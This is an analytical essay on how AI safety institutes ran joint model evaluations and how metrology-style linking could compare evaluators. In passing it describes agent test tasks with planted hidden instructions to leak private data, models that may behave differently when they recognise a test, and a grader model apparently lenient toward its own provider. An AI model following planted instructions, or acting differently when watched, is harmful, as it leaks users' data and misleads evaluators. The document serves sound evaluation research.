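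It is also unclear which models the institutes tested. Vij and colleagues name them as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), but say both have 20 to 30 billion parameters. The open-weight version of Mistral Large available at the time had 123 billion. Anyone who wants to repeat the test would first have to ask the organizers which model they used.

### Fraud and data leakage in nine languages

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. All members except the US took part. The exercise had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

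For the first part, Singapore gave two anonymous models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. Model A, a larger model with closed weights, behaved safely in 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller one with open weights, did so in 14 to 35%. The table shows the pass rates for four languages, in percent.

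| Language | Who scored the answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore | 57.1 | 24.4 |
| French | France | 51 | 35 |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | Canada | 47.4 | 20.5 |

With 156 tasks, each pass rate has an expanded uncertainty of 6 to 8 percentage points, if we treat the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks the institutes could have chosen. Model A's 9.7-point difference between English and Farsi would then have an expanded uncertainty of about 11 points. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller, because both languages used the same tasks and some of the sampling error cancels.

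These differences between languages may partly reflect differences between institutes, because each institute scored its own languages. Seah and colleagues found that some annotators forced every answer into pass or fail, while others more readily marked answers as impossible to assess. Scores from a strict annotator in one country and a lenient one in another would therefore appear to show a difference between languages. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's English scores. If they had scored the English answers independently, the organizers could have compared how strict each country was with Singapore.

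Translation added further differences. Canada left tool names in English because Farsi-speaking programmers normally do. Singapore replaced some Kenyan companies with Indian ones in the Hindi version. Some tools stopped working after translation, and Canada's team concluded that the agents often completed only part of a harmful task in Farsi because they could not operate the tools. Partial execution still counts as a failure. The team also suspected that the models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi only because they were worse at following instructions in that language, so they may become less safe as their Farsi improves.

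The same set of answers can receive different scores. Canada's chapter gives Model A's English pass rate as 57.1%, and France's gives it as 60%. Both seem to describe the same run, so the difference of about four or five tasks presumably comes from how the results were counted. Excluding eight unassessable tasks from the total would raise 57.1% to 60.1%, but neither chapter explains the difference.

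A single AI judge could replace the different national annotators, but the judges in this exercise were not accurate enough. Model C disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of answers, depending on the language, and Model D on 23 to 41%. Both disagreed most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. For a link, a constant error would matter less than one that changes from language to language. Canada's team found that, among answers people had rated the same in different languages, Model C's verdict changed in 5% of cases and Model D's in 15%. This would make Model C the better common instrument, but its disagreement with people varied by language, which suggests that even its error is not constant.

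### Three institutes, one cybersecurity test

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the same baseline test. Two open-weight models, E and F, had to solve practice hacking tasks, 40 from a difficult benchmark called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. The three institutes agreed on ten attempts per task, the same tools, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) and a temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) of 0.7. The UK also suggested shared code for connecting the models to Inspect, its testing software.

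This is close to a metrology comparison, and it was precise enough to detect fairly small differences between institutes. In the analysis of different prompts, the largest reported standard deviation between attempts on Intercode was 5.5 percentage points. With that standard deviation, the mean of ten attempts has a standard uncertainty of 1.7 points, and the difference between two institutes' means has an expanded uncertainty of about 5 points.

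The main analysis combines the results by model, benchmark and setting instead of by institute. Its statistical model estimates the effects of the token limit, tools, prompts and temperature, but does not include a term for the institute that ran the test. After the baseline, each institute varied different settings, so the effect of an institute's own computers could look like the effect of a setting. The baseline results, listed separately for each institute, would help distinguish the two effects.

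Most of the settings had little effect on the success rate. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents usually ran them through the command line instead. Asking the models to reason in a more structured way lowered their success rate on Intercode by 1 to 6 points.

Temperature had a larger effect, but only on one model. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, while Model F's changed little. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings explain the difference, since Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens at each step and Model E had no such limit. Fixing the temperature but not these settings therefore doesn't ensure equal conditions. The report's list of key findings mistakenly names Model F as the sensitive one, as does the web summary,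 UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

Faults in the test environment also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some faults would be the same for every institute. For example, one Intercode task named a file incorrectly, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Other faults depend on the institute's computers. In another task, the agents could not download a file that the evaluators could open in an ordinary browser. An institute whose test computers have better internet access might get higher scores, and the advantage would probably differ between models.

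### How much the harness can matter

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which evaluators run a model. The institutes made only mild changes to it in the cybersecurity tests, and the agents could work around most of them, so the results are only weak evidence that the harness's details hardly matter. The earlier exercises had already led the Network to warn that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

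Larger changes could have a much larger effect. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same long tasks (the figures are invented). One uses a standard harness, the same for every model, and the model scores 60%. The other uses software from the model's developer that lets the model draw on more of its earlier work during a task, and the model scores 90%.

This 30-point gap would be larger than the average gap of 23 points between Models A and B in the third exercise, so a reader could easily think the institutes had tested different models. Both scores would be useful, since the first allows a fair comparison with other companies' models and the second shows what the model can do with its developer's own software. But institutes that want to compare results have to decide in advance which one to measure.

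Treating the 30 points as a fixed correction between the two harnesses would also be risky. A model that already scores 80% cannot gain that much, and a developer's software may help its own models more than other developers' models. The error from an unusual harness may therefore not cancel in a link between two comparisons.

### Agreements between countries

Some cooperation takes place outside the joint exercises. An earlier memorandum between the UK and US institutes, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), provides for shared methods, staff exchanges and at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The Network's pilot, in which both institutes tested Llama, fits the description of such a test.

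Agreements on methods are of little use if an institute cannot get access to the model. In 2026 the US government asked American developers not to give the UK institute new models before release. Anthropic then stopped UK officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The US withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Any comparison then under way on an unreleased model could have lost a participant. Open-weight models avoid this risk, but they are often not the ones governments most want to evaluate.

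LBC also reports that the British prime minister wants a single set of global principles and standards for advanced AI, and plans to make this the main focus of the UK's G20 presidency. Common standards could help with protocols, but they would not replace measurements of the same model by several institutes.

### What a link would still need

The pilot is hard to assess as a basis for linking because its report names so few participants. The table compares the later tests with the main requirements for a link.

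| Requirement | Refusals in ten languages (February 2025) | Fraud and leakage (July 2025) | Cybersecurity (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Open weights, but one model's identity is unclear | Model B has open weights, Model A does not | Both models have open weights |
| Common protocol | Same settings, slightly different environments | Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes scored by language | Same baseline settings and tools |
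| Stated uncertainty | Mostly single runs | Single runs | Ten attempts per task, with 95% intervals |
| Reference value for institutes | None | None | None |
| Same test at several institutes | Singapore with Japan, and Singapore with Australia | Partly, since South Korea also ran Model A | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

The cybersecurity test is the closest to being usable. The three institutes could take the mean of their baseline results as a provisional reference value and calculate each institute's deviation from it without running the models again. The published intervals would not cover all the uncertainty, because they mainly reflect chance variation between attempts and tasks. A full uncertainty budget would also have to include differences in computers, internet access and software versions.

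A link between exercises also needs institutes that took part in more than one of them under comparable conditions. Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, and Australia did in the last two. Australia is the clearest candidate because it ran the same test as Singapore in the second exercise and the same test as the UK in the third. But the first of those tests was about refusing harmful requests in Mandarin and the other was about hacking, so the gap between Australia's and Singapore's results is almost no help in predicting the gap between Australia's and the UK's.

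The team behind a country's results may change as well. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five outside organizations that supplied researchers for the February exercise, including a national research agency and a university institute. If people with different habits run the next test, Australia's error may change even though the name on the report stays the same.

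Several members have no measurements of their own to link. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the exercises, although Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third. They argue that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, so that it doesn't depend on the institutes that control the infrastructure. For linking, direct access matters more than leadership, because an institute can be compared with others only if it runs the test itself.

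Dividing the work let the Network cover more languages and settings than if every institute had run every test. A little repetition, such as one small common test that each institute runs alongside its own share, would keep most of that advantage. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so the Network has had no recent chance to try this in public.

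## Linking AI evaluation networks: a design with a worked example

AI evaluators could adapt the method that metrologists use to link their comparisons. Several institutes would test one frozen model and agree on a reference score. Other institutes would join later in a second exercise, linked to the first by institutes that took part in both. No metrology or AI body appears to have proposed this, so the design below is hypothetical.

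Existing proposals and initiatives address the broader task of measuring AI systems rather than comparing the evaluators with each other. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from the UK's metrology institute, suggests a central independent resource for testing AI systems, with EURAMET and the BIPM helping to align standards across borders. The paper concedes that scientific rigour makes metrology institutes slow and that they have much less money and staff than the big technology companies. NPL has also announced a new centre for AI measurement. EURAMET (2025) invited research proposals on the uncertainty of AI outputs, and BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* (2024) reports a talk by Agnès Delaborde of France's LNE on controlling generative AI through metrology.

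### What the institutes would compare

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the result of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts or agent software, the computing budget, the grader and the date. In a comparison of evaluators, every institute uses the same model and benchmark version, which together serve as the transfer standard. An institute's deviation from the reference score therefore reflects its own choices and mistakes rather than the model.

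Unlike a travelling object, a file of model weights can be at every institute at once. If all institutes can run the same tasks on the same model in the same month, they should do so and avoid the added uncertainty of a link.

Linking is useful when institutes can't all take part in the same exercise. A region may want tasks in its own languages, or a new institute may open two years after the first exercise. Organizers may hesitate to give the original tasks to more people, since every copy makes a leak more likely. Long agent tasks can be too expensive for every institute to run in full.

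### Linking tests through shared models

AI researchers already use another kind of link, which connects tests instead of evaluators. The idea comes from school examinations, where examiners can put marks from two different exams on one scale if some students sat both.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, do this with AI models as the students. They use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

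p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The constant c allows for lucky guesses. Li and colleagues split a large benchmark into subsets and analyse each one separately, which is much faster but gives each subset its own scale. Because every model answered every question, a shift and a stretch can align the scales.

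Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar model to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, they would score 31% and 79%. On a harder one with D = 3 and the same α, they would score 6% and 33%.

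Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also fixed its slope at 1. Benchmarks connect only through models scored on several of them, and Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer.

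The main assumption is that a single number can describe a model's capability. This works fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise found that estimated abilities agreed closely across most of its pre-training benchmarks but less well across four benchmarks it used to study performance at test time.

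The formula also has no term for who ran the test. Many of the scores came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same agent software for every model. If an evaluator with unusually good agent software tested mainly one company's models, the calculation would attribute the software's effect to the models. Comparing evaluators could show how large such effects are.

| | Linking tests | Linking evaluators |
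|---|---|---|
| What connects the two sides | Models that took both tests | Institutes that took part in both exercises |
| What the link estimates | The capability of each model | The deviation of each institute |
| What has to stay the same | The models' relative ability from test to test | The linking institutes' errors |

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Five institutes give a frozen model the same set of tasks, set A. The model solves 62.0, 58.0, 60.5, 57.0 and 62.5% of them, and the mean, 60.0%, becomes the reference value. Each result has a standard uncertainty of 2.4 percentage points. This covers variation between runs and the effects of the institute's prompts, tools and grader, but not the choice of tasks, because all five institutes used the same ones.

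Institutes in one region later test the same model on a fresh set of tasks, set B, and each result has a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points. Institutes P and Q took part in both exercises, but institute N is new.

| Institute | Score on set A | Score on set B | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62.0 | 51.0 | 11.0 |
| Q | 58.0 | 48.0 | 10.0 |
| N | – | 43.5 | – |

The linking invariant is the mean, h = 10.5, so set B is about 10.5 points harder for this model. N's deviation from the reference value is:

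d = 43.5 + 10.5 − 60.0 = −6.0

Without the link, N would seem to be 16.5 points low, although most of that comes from the harder tasks.

Whether 6 points is too much depends on r, the correlation between a linking institute's errors in the two exercises. The uncertainty budget for a linked deviation, including the covariance between h and the reference value, gives:

r = 0: u²(d) = 6.25 + 6.01 + 1.15 − 2.30 = 11.10

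r = 0.8: u²(d) = 6.25 + 1.21 + 1.15 − 0.38 = 8.22

| r | Standard uncertainty of h | Expanded uncertainty of d | En |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.5 | −0.92 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.6 | −1.07 |

N passes if P's and Q's errors are unrelated from one exercise to the next, and fails if they mostly repeat. The result changes from pass to fail at r = 0.48. Cox and Shirono's method gives the same deviation for N, because P was 2 points above the reference value and Q was 2 below. But at r = 0 it gives an expanded uncertainty of 6.0, which puts N almost exactly on the limit.

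Institutes can estimate r much more easily than most metrology laboratories, because they can repeat a run as often as they can pay for it. Suppose that P's repeated runs scatter with a standard deviation of 1.0 on set A and 1.2 on set B. The rest of its uncertainty, about 2.2 points each time, comes from its set-up. If the set-up has the same effect on both sets:

r = (2.18 × 2.19) / (2.4 × 2.5) = 0.80

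That condition needs checking. If set B depends on a web browser and set A doesn't, a fault in P's browser tool affects only set B and lowers r.

More runs would also make the comparison more precise. If every institute averaged ten runs with this much scatter, r would rise to about 0.97 and N's expanded uncertainty would fall to 4.8 points. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty would come from N's own set-up and the reference value.

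After a failure, N should look for the cause. It could read the transcripts of tasks that P and Q solved but N did not, and might find a tool that never started or a grader that rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

A fixed shift in percentage points works only in the middle of the range. If the region had tested a stronger model and an institute had measured a score of 95% on set B, adding 10.5 points would give 105.5%. Institutes' errors also change near 0% and 100%; for example, a harness that adds 2 points at 60% cannot add 2 points at 99%.

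Log-odds avoid this problem. For a proportion p, they are:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. P's scores of 62% and 51% become 0.490 and 0.040, and Q's become 0.323 and −0.080, so the mean difference is 0.426. N's score of 43.5% becomes −0.261. Adding 0.426 gives 0.165, which corresponds to 54.1%, or 5.9 points below the reference value. En is −0.91 for r = 0 and −1.06 for r = 0.8, so the choice of scale hardly matters in the middle of the range. It matters near 100%, where a score of 95% on set B becomes 96.7% instead of 105.5%.

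In Ho and colleagues' formula, the log-odds of a score are α(C − D). If two tests have the same slope α, their log-odds differ by the same amount for every model, so a single shift can link them. If the slopes differ, the log-odds rise faster with C on one test than on the other, and no single shift fits every model.

Costa checked this for two widely used tests of general knowledge, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models that had taken both. In percentage points, the slope was 1.31, so two models 10 points apart on the old test would be about 13 apart on the new one. In log-odds, the slope was 0.98 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16), close to the slope of 1 that a pure shift would give. Log-odds do not remove all doubt about the link, because the interval from six models is wide and the tests differ in more than difficulty.

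A logarithmic scale was not enough for another pair of tests that Costa examined. The organization METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For seven models, the slope of version 1.1 results against version 1.0 results was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling under the old version would correspond to a factor of 2.3 under the new one.

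The same thing could happen with institutes if one institute's harness helps strong models more than weak ones. A comparison with a single frozen model cannot reveal this, so organizers should use several models of different strength. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a pure shift would take 23 to 31 common models, if the noise and the spread of scores stay as they were. Three or four would still be useful, but would reveal only large departures.

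Organizers should also avoid models that solve nearly everything. On one safety benchmark in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Item response theory still distinguished between them, but differences near 100% depend on a handful of prompts. A score of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so it cannot be used in the calculation without an adjustment.

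*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by comparing each of them with one fixed "anchor" model, and tested 22 anchors. A bad anchor lowered the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.30. An anchor that nearly always wins or loses gives little information about the other models. In the same way, a frozen model that solves all or none of the tasks would give little information about the institutes.

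### Whether there is anything to measure

The most basic objection is that AI scores do not measure an agreed quantity. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the field as having little metrology and largely incomparable results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that tests often fail to capture abstract concepts such as deception. "Cybersecurity ability", for example, has no definition comparable to that of mass, which does not depend on the balance used to measure it.

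The choice of grader alone can change the result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied several scoring methods to the same 2,160 agent runs. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge reached the same verdict on only 56.2% of the runs.

Metrologists handle a similar problem by having a procedure define the quantity, as they did with the dripping time of the 20-litre pipettes. An AI protocol could define its quantity as the share of set A that the frozen model solves with specified tools, a token limit and a scoring rule. That definition is enough for comparing evaluators. In the same study, the AI judge's repeated verdicts also matched 98.2% of the time, so its errors mostly repeat, as a link requires. However, good agreement between institutes would not show that their scores predict anything outside the test.

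This answer is less convincing when institutes try to measure the best a model can do. The Network's best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to always keep the scoring the same, but to let prompts and settings vary if the goal is to find out what a model can do. An institute that chooses poor prompts will then get a score that is too low. A high score is much harder to dismiss, provided the model did not cheat and the grader was right.

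The average of all institutes is therefore a bad reference value for this purpose, because the most skilful institute's success would count as an error. Organizers could instead use the highest score that a second institute has reproduced. They could also run two comparisons, one with a fixed harness and one in which each institute uses its own.

### Models and tasks that do not last

Using open-weight models protects a comparison from changes by the developer, but the institutes' skill at evaluating them may not carry over to the closed models that governments worry about most. In Costa's sample of 62 models, 26 had a METR measurement, but none of the 35 open-weight models did. The sample is incomplete, but it suggests that some of the most closely watched evaluations rarely use the models best suited to a comparison.

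If a closed model is necessary and becomes unavailable, the region could keep the link by using a different model, and h would then include the difference between the two. P's and Q's errors would have to be the same for both models, so the replacement should be similar in strength and work with the same tools.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour either. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they store the weights with less precision to save memory. A misconfigured prompt template can also degrade a model without any obvious sign. Even at temperature zero, answers can vary because of how a provider batches requests.

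Organizers could distribute the weights, the serving software, and a short set of prompts with known results that every institute runs first. If most participants normally test models over the internet, one shared server would be closer to their usual work. It would also remove serving errors from the comparison, leaving only the institutes' harnesses and graders to compare.

Leaked tasks are less of a threat here than in ordinary benchmarking, where a new model may have seen a published test during training. The model in this comparison is frozen, so it cannot learn from tasks leaked after its weights were fixed. An agent with internet access might still look up the answers, which organizers can prevent by cutting off access where the tasks don't need it. An institute could also tune its prompts to the leaked tasks. NAAIMES recommends tuning prompts on separate data, typically 70 to 80%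 of the tasks. In a comparison that would leave few tasks for the measurement, so the organizers should supply practice tasks instead.

### Institutes that improve

A link depends on P's and Q's errors staying the same, but AI evaluators often change their methods, as they should. Suppose that P improves its agent software between the exercises and scores 55% on set B instead of 51%. Its linking invariant falls from 11 to 7, and the mean falls to 8.5. N's deviation becomes −8.0 instead of −6.0, even though N has changed nothing.

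Comparing P with Q would not reveal this, because their invariants would differ by only 3 points, and the expanded uncertainty of that difference would be 4.3 even at r = 0.8.

P can remedy this by archiving the exact set-up it used for set A and running it on set B alongside the new one, an option that software allows and metrologists seldom have. The old set-up provides the link, and the difference between their results shows how much P has improved. P can also run the current set-up on set A to see whether it still gets 62%. NAAIMES already advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and all settings. To rerun an old set-up, they would also have to keep the grader, which is possible only if it is an open-weight model or a program.

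### Models that recognize a test

Models may behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being evaluated. If the frozen model detects evaluation equally often at every institute, the effect cancels in the deviations, but if only one institute's prompts reveal the evaluation, the effect correctly appears in that institute's deviation.

The reference score could still badly misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary use, and no link can correct that. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report when a model says it is being tested, but notes that a model may notice without saying so. A comparison should therefore begin with tasks in which the model has little reason to hold back, such as ordinary programming, rather than with tests of whether it refuses harmful requests.

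### Software that everyone shares

Many institutes use the same testing software, such as Inspect or Moonshot. NAAIMES recommends such frameworks because they reduce individual programming errors and make results easier to repeat. But a fault in a shared framework affects every institute that uses it. If a fault lowered all five scores on set A by 5 points, the reference value would be 60 instead of 65, and the institutes' deviations from it would not change. An institute using its own, correct software would then appear to score 5 points too high.

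An update between exercises could be equally misleading. If a new version raised P's and Q's scores on set B by 3 points, both linking invariants would fall by 3 points and still agree. Regional institutes that used the new version would be unaffected, because their scores would rise by the same amount. The result for an institute that used different software would be 3 points too low.

Shared graders raise the same problem. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5, as a judge, was about 0.11 more lenient on a probability scale towards its own provider's model, after allowing for its general leniency. The evidence is not strong, since the 95% interval of a related estimate includes zero. But if every institute used that judge to grade a model from the same company, comparing their results would not reveal any such bias.

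At least one linking institute should therefore use independent software and a grader from a different provider than the model. Organizers can also test the framework directly by checking that, on every task, a correct solution written by a person passes and an empty answer fails. They can test the grader by including answers that experts have already scored.

### Limits on sharing

Governments will not share everything, as Canada's exception for sensitive test data shows. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the US now also runs a classified benchmarking process and that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the Network began.

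Institutes need to share very little to create a link. Each has to disclose its scores on a harmless common test, their uncertainties and an estimate of r, but can keep its sensitive tests private. Two institutes that trust each other could compare results on a secret test, and one of them could also take part in the open comparison. An institute outside the Network could join a single exercise without becoming a member.

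However, competence on harmless tasks may not extend to secret ones, which can require different experts and graders. Political decisions can also remove a linking institute at short notice. If P withdrew before the regional exercise, N's deviation would be −6.5 instead of −6.0, and nobody could check whether Q had changed. Three linking institutes from different countries would be safer than two.

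### Which arrangement would suit AI

The worked example follows metrology's usual hierarchy of one central exercise with regional branches. The results are easy to use, but someone has to choose the five central institutes, and the others may resent the choice. Also, if the regional exercises took place three years after the central one, as can easily happen in metrology, the institutes would be demonstrating their skill on a model that few people still used.

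A permanent reference service would let an institute take the test whenever it was ready. The host would keep the frozen models on a server, along with a stock of unpublished tasks, and compare each institute's score with a fixed reference value. Since the weights do not drift, the host would mainly have to repeat a set of standard runs to check that changes in hardware and serving software had not affected the results. It would also have to replace tasks gradually, since each institute that takes the test sees them, while keeping enough old ones to connect one year's version to the next.

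NPL's proposed testing resource could develop into such a service, although NPL intended it for testing AI systems, not for comparing evaluators. The obstacles are money and trust. A government might not want its institute's performance to depend on a server in another country, and a fault at the host would affect every result.

Overlapping regional exercises would require the least agreement. Each group would choose its own model and tasks, as long as it shared at least two institutes with a neighbouring group. This resembles what the Network already does, and it suits tests in different languages. But uncertainty grows with each added link. If N's result needed two further links as good as the one in the example, its expanded uncertainty would rise from 5.6 to 6.4 points at r = 0.8, and from 6.5 to 9.4 at r = 0. Metrologists are still working on such networks. A EURAMET project on bilateral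 comparisons reported in March 2025 that its partners considered the original scope too narrow and had drafted a broader proposal.

The reference service looks like the best long-term arrangement, because a frozen model provides the stable reference that most fields of metrology lack. Overlapping exercises are the more realistic start, because they need no new institution and a reference service could later adopt their models and tasks.

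### Minimum first steps

The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia could begin, since they have already run the same cybersecurity test on open-weight models. They would need to do at least the following:

- Choose two or three open-weight models that solve roughly 30 to 70% of the tasks, and archive the weights with the serving software.
- Prepare two unpublished task sets of the same kind, and confirm that correct solutions pass and empty answers fail.
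- Agree on a protocol before anyone runs a test. It should name the linking institutes and specify the scoring rule, the token limit, the scale (percentages or log-odds) and the method of calculating the link.
- Run each set at least five times per institute, and report the variation between runs separately from the uncertainty due to the set-up. This provides the information for estimating r.
- Send all scores to a neutral party before sharing any of them.
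- Archive every linking institute's set-up, and run it again next to the current one in the second exercise.
- Publish the result for each task, unless the tasks have to stay secret. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows how such data can reveal faulty questions, which an average score hides.
- Report the grader in a common form. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, already asks which model did the grading, whether anyone modified it, and how well it agreed with another grader.
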